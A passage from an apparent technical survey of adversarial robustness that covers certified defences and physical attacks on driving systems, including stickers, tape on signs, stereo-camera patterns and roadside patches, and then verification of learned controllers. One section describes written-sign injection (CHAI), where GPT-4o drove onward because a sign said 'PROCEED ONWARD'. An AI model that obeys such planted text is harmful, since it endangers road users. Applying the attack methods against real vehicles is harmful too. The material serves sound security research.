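Melis and colleagues' table helps to separate the causes of the gap. For their student network at 8/255, fewer than 1% of the images withstand the best attacks but can't be certified by the verifier, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by less than 1 point. The teacher, which has the same layers, was 5 points more accurate under attack and 20 points more accurate on clean images. These differences are a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by making a network of this design provable. The rest of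 the gap probably comes mainly from size and data. These networks have only seven layers, while the RobustBench leader is far larger and was trained on a huge number of synthetic images. Nobody has yet shown that certified training for $L_\infty$ would gain as much from the same resources.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took up an idea that others had proposed and proved the best possible guarantee for it. Given any classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the image, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

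$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ labels a noisy copy of $x$ "panda" with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker shifts $x$ by $\delta$, which shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. How far can the attacker shift $x$ before "panda" loses its majority?

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with $p$. Cohen and colleagues showed that it has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, so only the noise in that one direction matters. For a share $p$ of the cloud to lie on the panda side, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution falls. Shifting the cloud by $\|\delta\|_2$ towards the boundary leaves a share of

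$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

on the panda side. This is more than half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the guaranteed radius is about 1.16. The guarantee holds for networks of any size or design. But the network needs to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise. Their ImageNet classifiers had certified accuracies of 49% at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3.

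### Sampling, and a small chance of error

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that $p$ almost certainly exceeds. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes tests on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, using at most 10,000 noisy copies.

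The guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, so up to about ten in 10,000 certificates could be expected to be wrong. The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the program returned no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could exploit this by altering images to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier gives no label rather than a wrong one.

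### A poor fit for small changes everywhere

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. Changing every value of a 299 × 299 colour image by 8/255 produces a change with an $L_2$ size of about 16.2, fourteen times as large. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over all 268,203 values alters each by little more than half a brightness level.

An $L_2$ radius $R$ covers every $L_\infty$ change up to $R/\sqrt{d}$. To cover 8/255 on this image with $p = 0.99$, $\sigma$ would need to be about 7, or seven times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels can be averaged, but averaging this image down to 32 × 32 pixels would still leave noise of about 0.75, enough to hide most of the picture. A better proof would not help much either, because Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing guarantees an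 $L_2$ ball and nothing beyond it if only the vote shares of $f$ are known.

### Guarantees from a single pass

Networks with a small Lipschitz constant offer $L_2$ guarantees without sampling. Multiplying the layers' constants gave a useless bound for AlexNet, but the product is exactly 1 if each layer has a constant of 1 and so cannot stretch a change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds such a network mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. If every layer also preserves most of the differences between images, the bound is reasonably tight. One ordinary pass through the network then gives the margin, which determines the guaranteed radius.

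Such networks used to stop improving at modest sizes, but Hu and colleagues trained theirs with up to two billion parameters and still saw gains. With synthetic training images, their best CIFAR-10 network had 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy. The certified figure is for an $L_2$ budget of 36/255, or 0.14, so it can't be compared directly with SortNet's 40.4%. SortNet's budget allows a shift of 8/255 in every value, which has an $L_2$ size of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image.

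On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1. Seven years earlier, Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% at that radius by using randomised smoothing with a much smaller network. However, smoothing requires thousands of passes per image, and there is a small chance that its certificate is wrong.

### Stickers, and images that are already altered

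These guarantees are of little use against physical attacks. The bold colours on a pair of eyeglass frames can amount to an $L_2$ change of about 49, some forty times the radius in the example above. A useful guarantee against stickers must instead cover any change within a small area, anywhere in the image.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, even when the attacker keeps to the stated norm. A certificate shows only that a label is stable, so if someone has already altered an image enough to make the classifier confidently wrong, the program may certify the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by revealing how far they need to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people trusted with access to the model.

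## From laboratory signs to working vehicles, 2019–2026

The stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018 tested detectors on their own. In a working vehicle, a detector's output goes through several more programs before it affects the vehicle's motion, and each program can filter out an error or pass it on.

### Between an image and a manoeuvre

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) divides a camera-based driving system into sensing, perception, tracking, trajectory prediction and motion planning. Perception finds the objects in each frame. Tracking links them from frame to frame, so an object the detector briefly misses stays in the car's model of the road. Some systems also ignore anything that appears too briefly. According to Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, a projected image had to last about 125 milliseconds before a system from Mobileye, a supplier of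 driving cameras, responded to it. A car at 60 km/h travels about two metres in that time.

Some vehicles combine the camera's output with radar, a stored map, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A disagreement between these sources can expose a false reading, unless they share the same weakness. An error may also be harmless because it doesn't change the planner's decision, for instance if the car has to stop for traffic anyway. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection could still have no effect on a complete driving system.

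Limits on how quickly the steering can change also make attacks harder. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated that fooling a lane-keeping system for one camera frame at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, because the steering angle can change only slightly before the next frame arrives. An attacker therefore has to fool many frames in a row, while each turn of the wheel changes what the camera sees next.

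Persistent errors can get through all these stages. In the attack from *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, a fixed pattern on one car makes a second car's system misjudge the first car's position. The later stages respond as if the first car were cutting in, and the second car brakes.

### Lane stickers and a strip of tape

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described two attacks on a Tesla's cameras. One used an adversarial image to switch on the automatic wipers. In the other, stickers on the road led Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to steer into the oncoming lane. Sato and colleagues point out that the stickers imitated lane lines on a stretch of road that had none, so the test was outside the conditions lane-keeping systems are designed for.

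Tesla replied that the wiper test had used a television in front of the windscreen, which no driver would encounter. It also dismissed the lane test as "not a real-world concern", because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

Later in 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign reader. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the computer-security company McAfee, then showed that misreading a sign could change a car's speed. McAfee's researchers tested two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. Stickers designed to fool the researchers' own webcam classifier also made the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a single strip of black tape about two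 inches long, which still worked. The tape slightly altered the shape of a digit and did not need the precision of an optimised pattern.

With one version of Tesla's cruise control, the false reading made the car accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached 85 mph. This worked only if the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. According to McAfee, neither company announced plans to fix the older system, but Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the problem. The trick did not work on a 2020 car with the latest camera, in what McAfee called very limited testing. Mobileye added, in a statement quoted in News Sniffer's copy of *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, that autonomous vehicles would also check their cameras against crowdsourced maps.

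### Less time than a driver needs

In its reply about the lane test, Tesla assumed that a driver has time to react. Sato and colleagues tried to make the car leave its lane before the driver could react. They counted an attack as successful only if this happened in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as a typical reaction time.

The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. It disguised its pattern as dirt on a road-repair patch and left the real lane lines visible. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, it succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, and the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds or less on average. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

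The researchers also tested a real Toyota Camry at about 28 mph, feeding false lane positions from a simulated attack directly into OpenPilot's software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard obstacles beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. The test shows what happens once lane detection has failed, but not how often a printed patch would make it fail at full scale. The researchers had some evidence on that point from a miniature road scene, where printed patches misled the lane detector under 12 lighting conditions.

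The Camry's other safety features did not help. The lane-departure warning used the same lane detector, so it failed at the same time. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of only 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never came on. Sato and colleagues suspect that carmakers set emergency braking to act only when a crash is almost certain, to avoid false alarms.

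The researchers also tried five ways of cleaning up the camera image, including compression and blurring. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They thought cross-checking against a detailed map was more practical than adding lidar to cheaper cars, but neither was widely used for lane keeping at the time.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

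In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of commercial systems. They used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands, and agreed with the manufacturers not to say exactly which. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, including the 2018 stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. Each attack came in two versions, designed against different research detectors. The researchers used only signs that each car could read, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, and tried each combination three times.

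| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid it | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the inventors' own tests on unfamiliar research models. Those earlier rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest earlier rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. One version of the 2018 stickers, with an earlier rate of only 18.9%, hid the second car's stop sign every time.

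Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to a memory for signs. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $x$ in each of $m$ such moments, the chances are

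$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the chance of success is 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for faking one. This memory protects against hidden signs much better than the majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017, but it makes fake signs more dangerous.

When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to their own measurements, the success rate of the 2018 stickers fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for a whole approach, even against the detector they were designed for. The formula treats the moments as independent, but an attack that works in one frame probably works in the next as well, so the real drop may be smaller.

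Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it also resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. The test also favoured the cars because the researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, giving each car about six times as long to detect a sign as at 30 mph. The researchers estimate that their results represent at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted every car sold by five brands, not just the models they tested.

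### Stripes that change the distance

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in images from two lenses. The closer the point is, the further it shifts between the images. With a shift of $d$ pixels, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the lenses. The program needs to find the right match first, and on a repeating pattern several positions look equally good. Suppose the true shift is 12 pixels and the pattern repeats every 4. The program might choose a shift of 8, which makes the object seem half as far away again, or 16, which makes it seem a quarter closer.

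*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used simple repeating patterns to control depth errors in stereo cameras. The patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem too close (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026).

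The attack used no adversarial optimisation, and it worked on two classical matching algorithms as well as three neural networks. It also worked on a model that combined stereo images with lidar, so adding a second sensor does not automatically remove the error. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. Retraining a network on more examples would not address that cause. The team instead developed checks that detect ambiguous matches and suppress the false distances.

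An earlier attack on stereo cameras, *DoubleStar* (2021), created false obstacles by shining lights at the two lenses. Repeating a pattern is not always enough to mislead the cameras. In *DepthVanish* (2025), the system estimated that a plain repeated patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres away. How a pattern lines up with the camera's pixels may explain why some patterns work and others don't.

### Driving systems that read

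Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to choose the car's actions. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, with patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian crossing, in 73.5–76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8–6.3% without an attack. The errors lasted 6 to 8 consecutive frames. Frames were half a second apart, so the errors lasted three to four seconds, which is too long for most tracking to compensate for.

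These models also read text, so an attacker can target them with written commands. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and appearance of legible signs that tell a vehicle what to do. They tested printed signs on a small robot car, with a second robot blocking its way. The table shows how often two models output the command the attacker wanted, first on digitally altered street scenes and then on images from the robot's camera.

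| Model | Street scenes, no sign | Street scenes, sign | Robot, no sign | Robot, sign on obstacle | Robot, sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The attack lost little or no effectiveness when the signs were printed, although the two tasks were different. In one case, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but recommended moving forward because the sign said "PROCEED ONWARD". The model had read the sign correctly but wrongly followed it as an instruction.

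Vehicles need to follow some signs, so ignoring all text would not solve this. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports tests on edited street scenes in which an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement in one scene and drove past a "Road Closed" sign in another. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a vehicle has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation.

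### From simulation to the road

Fernandez and colleagues justify using a simulator by citing research in which weaknesses found in simulation carried over reliably to physical systems. The measured drop in an attack's success depends on what else changes in the move from simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) put camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car and fooled detectors 66–73% of the time, about 10% less than in simulation. Wang's commercial cars were a much harder test, because the attackers did not know the software and the detector's output passed through the rest of the system before reaching the driver. The largest drops therefore seem to come from attacking an unknown product rather than from printing a pattern.

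*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that many patch studies have relied mainly on digital images. Physical tests can also be less demanding than ordinary traffic. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a small research detector failed for more than two seconds to detect a pedestrian holding a patch, but the car was moving at only about 7 km/h and the camera was a phone.

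When one network plans a car's path directly from images, there are fewer separate stages to catch an error. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers used a sequence of changing patches to steer a physical test vehicle left and right as intended in both places they tried it. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on recorded drives and found that they raised the share of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner. On a single drive examined separately, the patches caused more collisions but never sent a car off the road or the wrong way.

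### Harm outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports malicious use of such an attack on a public road. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of Tencent Keen Security Lab's research. That is limited reassurance, since a crash caused by an altered sign could easily be blamed on an ordinary recognition error. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time", and one of its researchers told Fortune (2020) that real attacks were improbable until cars became truly autonomous. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, but the commercial cars in these tests all had a human driver.

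Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo-camera study, told the University of Florida that the same errors can happen without an attacker, for example when a camera faces the regular stripes of a fence.

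## From a single answer to a feedback loop: verifying learned controllers, 2017–2022

A classifier's mistake produces a wrong label, but when a network controls a system, a mistake also changes the network's next input. Engineers call this arrangement a feedback loop, or closed loop. Researchers reused the attacks and bounds developed for image classifiers, but they also needed methods from control engineering to prove that a loop is safe.

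### Attacks on learned policies

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that had learned to play four Atari video games from screen images.

FGSM needs a correct label, which a game doesn't provide. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy usually plays well, so they treated its preferred action as the correct label and used FGSM to push the network away from it. In many cases, a perturbation budget of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale cut the average score by at least half. That budget is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the altered frame as one would erase the change. An attack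 this faint would have to alter the numbers inside the program rather than the picture on the screen.

When the limit applied to the total change instead of the change per pixel, the attack altered a few pixels strongly. In one frame of Pong, it added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Perturbations made for one policy also lowered the scores of other policies for the same game, including some trained with a different algorithm, though usually by less. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also found that very small FGSM changes easily fooled policies for Pong.

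### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) explain in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a classifier's certificate is of limited use to a robot because it shows whether the label could change, but not what to do if it could. The robot still has to act. Some wrong actions are much worse than others, and each action affects the situations that follow.

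The same three researchers had proposed a solution a year earlier. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a network that estimates a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$. The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation, such as positions and speeds, and the value is the total future reward the robot can expect. An ordinary policy picks the action with the highest value in the observed state $\hat{s}$. Their policy assumes that the true state could be anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the observed one, and picks the action with the best worst case:

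$$a^* = \arg\max_a \ \min_{\|s - \hat{s}\| \le \varepsilon} Q(s, a)$$

Suppose driving straight is worth 0.9 if a pedestrian is exactly where the sensor indicates, but −0.2 if the pedestrian is slightly to the right. If swerving is worth at least 0.5 in every case, the robot swerves.

Finding the exact minimum would take too long on a moving robot, so Lütjens and colleagues used a guaranteed lower bound from Fast-Lin, CROWN's predecessor. They extended Fast-Lin to allow a separate $\varepsilon$ for each input, because a robot's inputs mix distances, speeds and angles. Choosing among 11 directions took about 20 milliseconds.

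They tested the method on a simulated cart that must balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The ordinary policy scored 199 with accurate observations and 141 with noisy ones, and the cautious policy raised the noisy score to 180. In a simulation with a pedestrian, a larger $\varepsilon$ led to fewer collisions under both noise and attack. But when $\varepsilon$ exceeded about 0.1, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

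Lütjens and colleagues suspected that such a large $\varepsilon$ included states far from the training data, where the network's values were inaccurate. The bound is guaranteed only for those values, which may be wrong. Guaranteeing where a robot will go also requires a model of how it moves.

### From a ball around an image to a set of starting states

Several papers that try to prove such guarantees give adversarial examples as a reason. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) begin *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* by saying that machine learning's vulnerability to attack restricts its use in safety-critical systems. In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) consider the problem worse in a feedback loop, where a small disturbance can greatly change the system's behaviour over time. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial for control engineers,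 Everett (2021) notes that many of the tools for analysing networks came from computer vision and machine learning.

The question, however, is different for a loop:

| | Image classifier | Controlled system |
|---|---|---|
| Set to check | Every image within ε of one photograph | Every state the system might start in |
| Calculation | The network gives one answer | The network acts, the system moves, and the cycle repeats |
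| Property to prove | The label stays the same | The system never enters an unsafe region, or it reaches a goal |

The reachable set $R_t$ contains every state the system could be in after $t$ steps. If $f$ moves the system forward by one step under the network's control, then

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = f(R_t)$$

where $X_0$ is the set of starting states. The system is safe if no $R_t$ overlaps the unsafe region, and it reaches its goal by step $N$ if all of $R_N$ lies inside the goal region.

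Computing $R_t$ exactly is usually too hard, so most tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set avoids the unsafe region, the system does too. If the two overlap, the proof fails, although the system may still be safe.

A typical calculation has five steps:

1. Take a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the controller's output for all states in the set, using bound propagation or a similar method.
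3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could reach by the next step.
4. Check that this new set does not overlap the unsafe region.
5. Treat the new set as the starting set and go back to step 2.

Real vehicles move continuously, but a network issues commands only at intervals. Xiang and colleagues therefore hold each command constant until the next one and use existing methods for differential equations to bound the motion in between.

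### How the error grows

A system with a single number as its state shows what can go wrong. Left alone, the state $x$ would grow by 20% at each step, and the controller adds a correction $u$:

$$x^+ = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = -0.7x$$

Together these give $x^+ = 0.5x$, so the state halves at every step. If $x$ starts anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, the next state lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

Now suppose a program bounds the two parts separately. It finds that $1.2x$ lies in $[-1.2, 1.2]$ and $u$ in $[-0.7, 0.7]$, and adds the two ranges to get $[-1.9, 1.9]$. That range is valid but much too wide, because it allows $x = 1$ together with $u = 0.7$, although the controller gives $-0.7$ at that point. The next step starts from the widened range and multiplies it by 1.9 again. If states beyond 3 are unsafe, the proof fails at the second step, even though the real system moves toward zero. Everett, Habibi and How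 (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that Xiang's method works roughly this way.

The solution is to track how $u$ depends on $x$. If the program writes the state as a symbol $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, the two parts are $1.2\alpha$ and $-0.7\alpha$. Their sum is $0.5\alpha$, so the exact range is −0.5 to 0.5.

With a neural network, some error usually remains. A ReLU network can represent this controller exactly as $u = -0.7\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.7\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, but both units are unstable, so bound propagation encloses each between straight lines. Fast-Lin's lines give

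$$-0.7x - 0.35 \ \le\ u \ \le\ -0.7x + 0.35$$

The next state is therefore within 0.35 of $0.5x$, which puts it between −0.85 and 0.85. (CROWN's choice of slopes happens to give the exact range here.) The table shows the results over more steps.

| After step | True range | Parts bounded separately | Relation kept, with Fast-Lin's lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.9 | ±0.85 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±3.6 | ±0.72 |
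| 5 | ±0.03 | ±24.8 | ±0.44 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±613 | ±0.20 |

Keeping the relation makes the computed range shrink, though more slowly than the real one. After ten steps, the computed range is about 200 times too wide. A loose bound for an image classifier reduces precision once, but in a feedback loop the looseness carries over from each step to the next.

### Sets that remember where they came from

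Many tools therefore describe a set of states with symbols instead of a plain range for each variable. A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and several directions $v_i$, each multiplied by its own symbol:

$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

A star set also allows linear conditions that link the symbols, such as $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$, so it can have slanted cuts that a zonotope cannot. If the system follows a linear rule, the program applies that rule to the centre and the directions and leaves the conditions unchanged, which introduces no error. The program can handle an unstable ReLU exactly by splitting the set in two, as branch and bound does, but the number of sets can double with each such unit.

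Taylor models suit nonlinear systems. They express the current state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval that covers the error.

### Tools for closing the loop

Sherlock and ReachNN, both from 2019, replace the network with polynomials and a bound on the error. According to Hu and colleagues, Sherlock's approach applies only to ReLU networks, whereas ReachNN works with any activation function that has a finite Lipschitz constant.

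Verisig (2019) was designed for networks with sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve $\sigma$. The slope of this curve is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, so the curve solves a simple differential equation. Verisig uses this equation to turn the whole network into a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches. It then passes this model and the equations of motion to Flow\*, an existing program for hybrid systems.

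NNV (2020) uses star sets. According to Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), these can give the exact reachable set for a linear system controlled by a ReLU network, but finding it takes a lot of computation when the starting set is large.

Reach-SDP describes each ReLU, with input $x$ and output $y$, by three conditions:

$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y^2 = xy$$

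The last condition means that $y$ equals either 0 or $x$. Hu and colleagues combine such conditions for the whole network and use semidefinite programming to find a set that encloses every possible next state.

Everett and colleagues replaced these conditions with CROWN's straight lines, which give state-dependent limits on the command. Substituting those limits into the equations of motion leaves only linear programs to solve. Their method, Reach-LP, is much faster than Reach-SDP but less precise.

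They recover the precision by partitioning. They cut the starting set into pieces, follow each piece separately and combine the results. Partitioning helps even the crude method from the example. With $n$ equal pieces, bounding the parts separately gives a first-step range of $\pm(0.5 + 1.4/n)$, so 16 pieces reduce the bound from 1.9 to about 0.59. But with six variables, dividing the range of each into 16 would produce almost 17 million pieces.

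Everett and colleagues compared the methods on a standard problem in which the state consists of position and velocity, and the network sets the acceleration. The network had two layers of five ReLUs, and partitioning used 16 pieces. An error of 206 in the table means the computed region had 207 times the area of the smallest box around a sample of simulated states.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
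| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 347.14 s | 19.35 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 9.87 s | 19.87 |

Partitioned Reach-LP had a tenth of the error of plain Reach-SDP and took half the time. Partitioned Reach-SDP had almost the same precision as partitioned Reach-LP but took 35 times as long. All the methods except plain Reach-LP proved that the system would reach its goal in five steps without crossing a position limit. The proofs succeeded despite errors of this size, probably because the controller had brought the real states into a very small region.

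On a network with ten layers of five units, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75. Everett and colleagues also bounded the states a simulated drone could reach during 1.2 seconds of flight, which took 4.89 seconds to compute. In one version, they allowed a sensor error at every step of the feedback loop, bounded like the $\varepsilon$-ball in image attacks. Reach-LP was their own method, and their main comparison used a network with only ten ReLUs, while each ACAS Xu network has 300.

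### What control engineers already had

Control engineers had been computing reachable sets for decades. Everett and colleagues list Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which find reachable sets by solving a differential equation over the whole space of states, as well as the programs SpaceEx, Flow\*, CORA and C2E2. Flow\* dates from 2013, the year the first gradient attacks on neural networks appeared. Constrained zonotopes, which are equivalent to star sets, also came from work on ordinary control systems. None of these programs handled a neural network as the controller. Xiang and colleagues describe the network as the main obstacle, since extensive tools already existed for the motion. Research on adversarial examples therefore gave control verification mainly fast methods for bounding a network's outputs, and part of the reason for needing them.

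That tradition also includes methods that work backwards from unsafe states. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) starts with an obstacle and encloses all the states from which the network would steer a vehicle into it within a given time. The vehicle is safe for that time if its current state is outside this set. An enclosure that is too large also includes safe states. Partitioning both the obstacle and the set of earlier states reduced this error almost tenfold for the same computing time.

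### Collisions with perfect sensors

Bak and Tran applied a backward calculation to the early ACAS Xu prototype, whose networks advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Katz and colleagues had proved properties of single advisories, but such proofs don't rule out a collision, because a turn may come too late or later advisories may undo it.

Bak and Tran made the conditions easy for the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed each advisory immediately, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, flew straight at a constant speed. Each encounter began outside the system's range, with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart. Bak and Tran defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

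Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to a network, so a program could run the network on every relevant grid point instead of bounding its output. For the first search, they divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 cases. For each case, the program worked out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the grid points at which the network would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It repeated this second by second until no earlier states were left or it reached a possible starting state. In the latter case, it replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding their inputs.

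The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the intruder was flying at 1,113 feet per second and the other aircraft at 140. The network ordered a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, and every later advisory was also a right turn, but within a minute the two aircraft were about 310 feet apart. A check of the first advisory alone would have found nothing wrong.

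In another encounter, the aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. Engineers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

In both encounters the intruder flew at about 750 mph, eight to ten times as fast as the other aircraft. Such encounters are probably rare, but the networks were trained for speeds in this range. The search also found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second (about 266 mph). Shortly before the collision, the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so the angle given to the network jumped from −180° to 180°, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think this jump probably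 caused the collision. A test of small input changes could easily miss the jump, because the two angles describe almost the same position but are at opposite ends of the input range.

Bak and Tran found far fewer failures with random simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each at equal altitude, and an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision. The advised aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, while the backward search found an equal-altitude collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one simulated encounter in 21 million ended in a collision.

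Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the advised aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. The proof also checks the distance only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could pass within 500 feet between checks. Bak and Tran suggest that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

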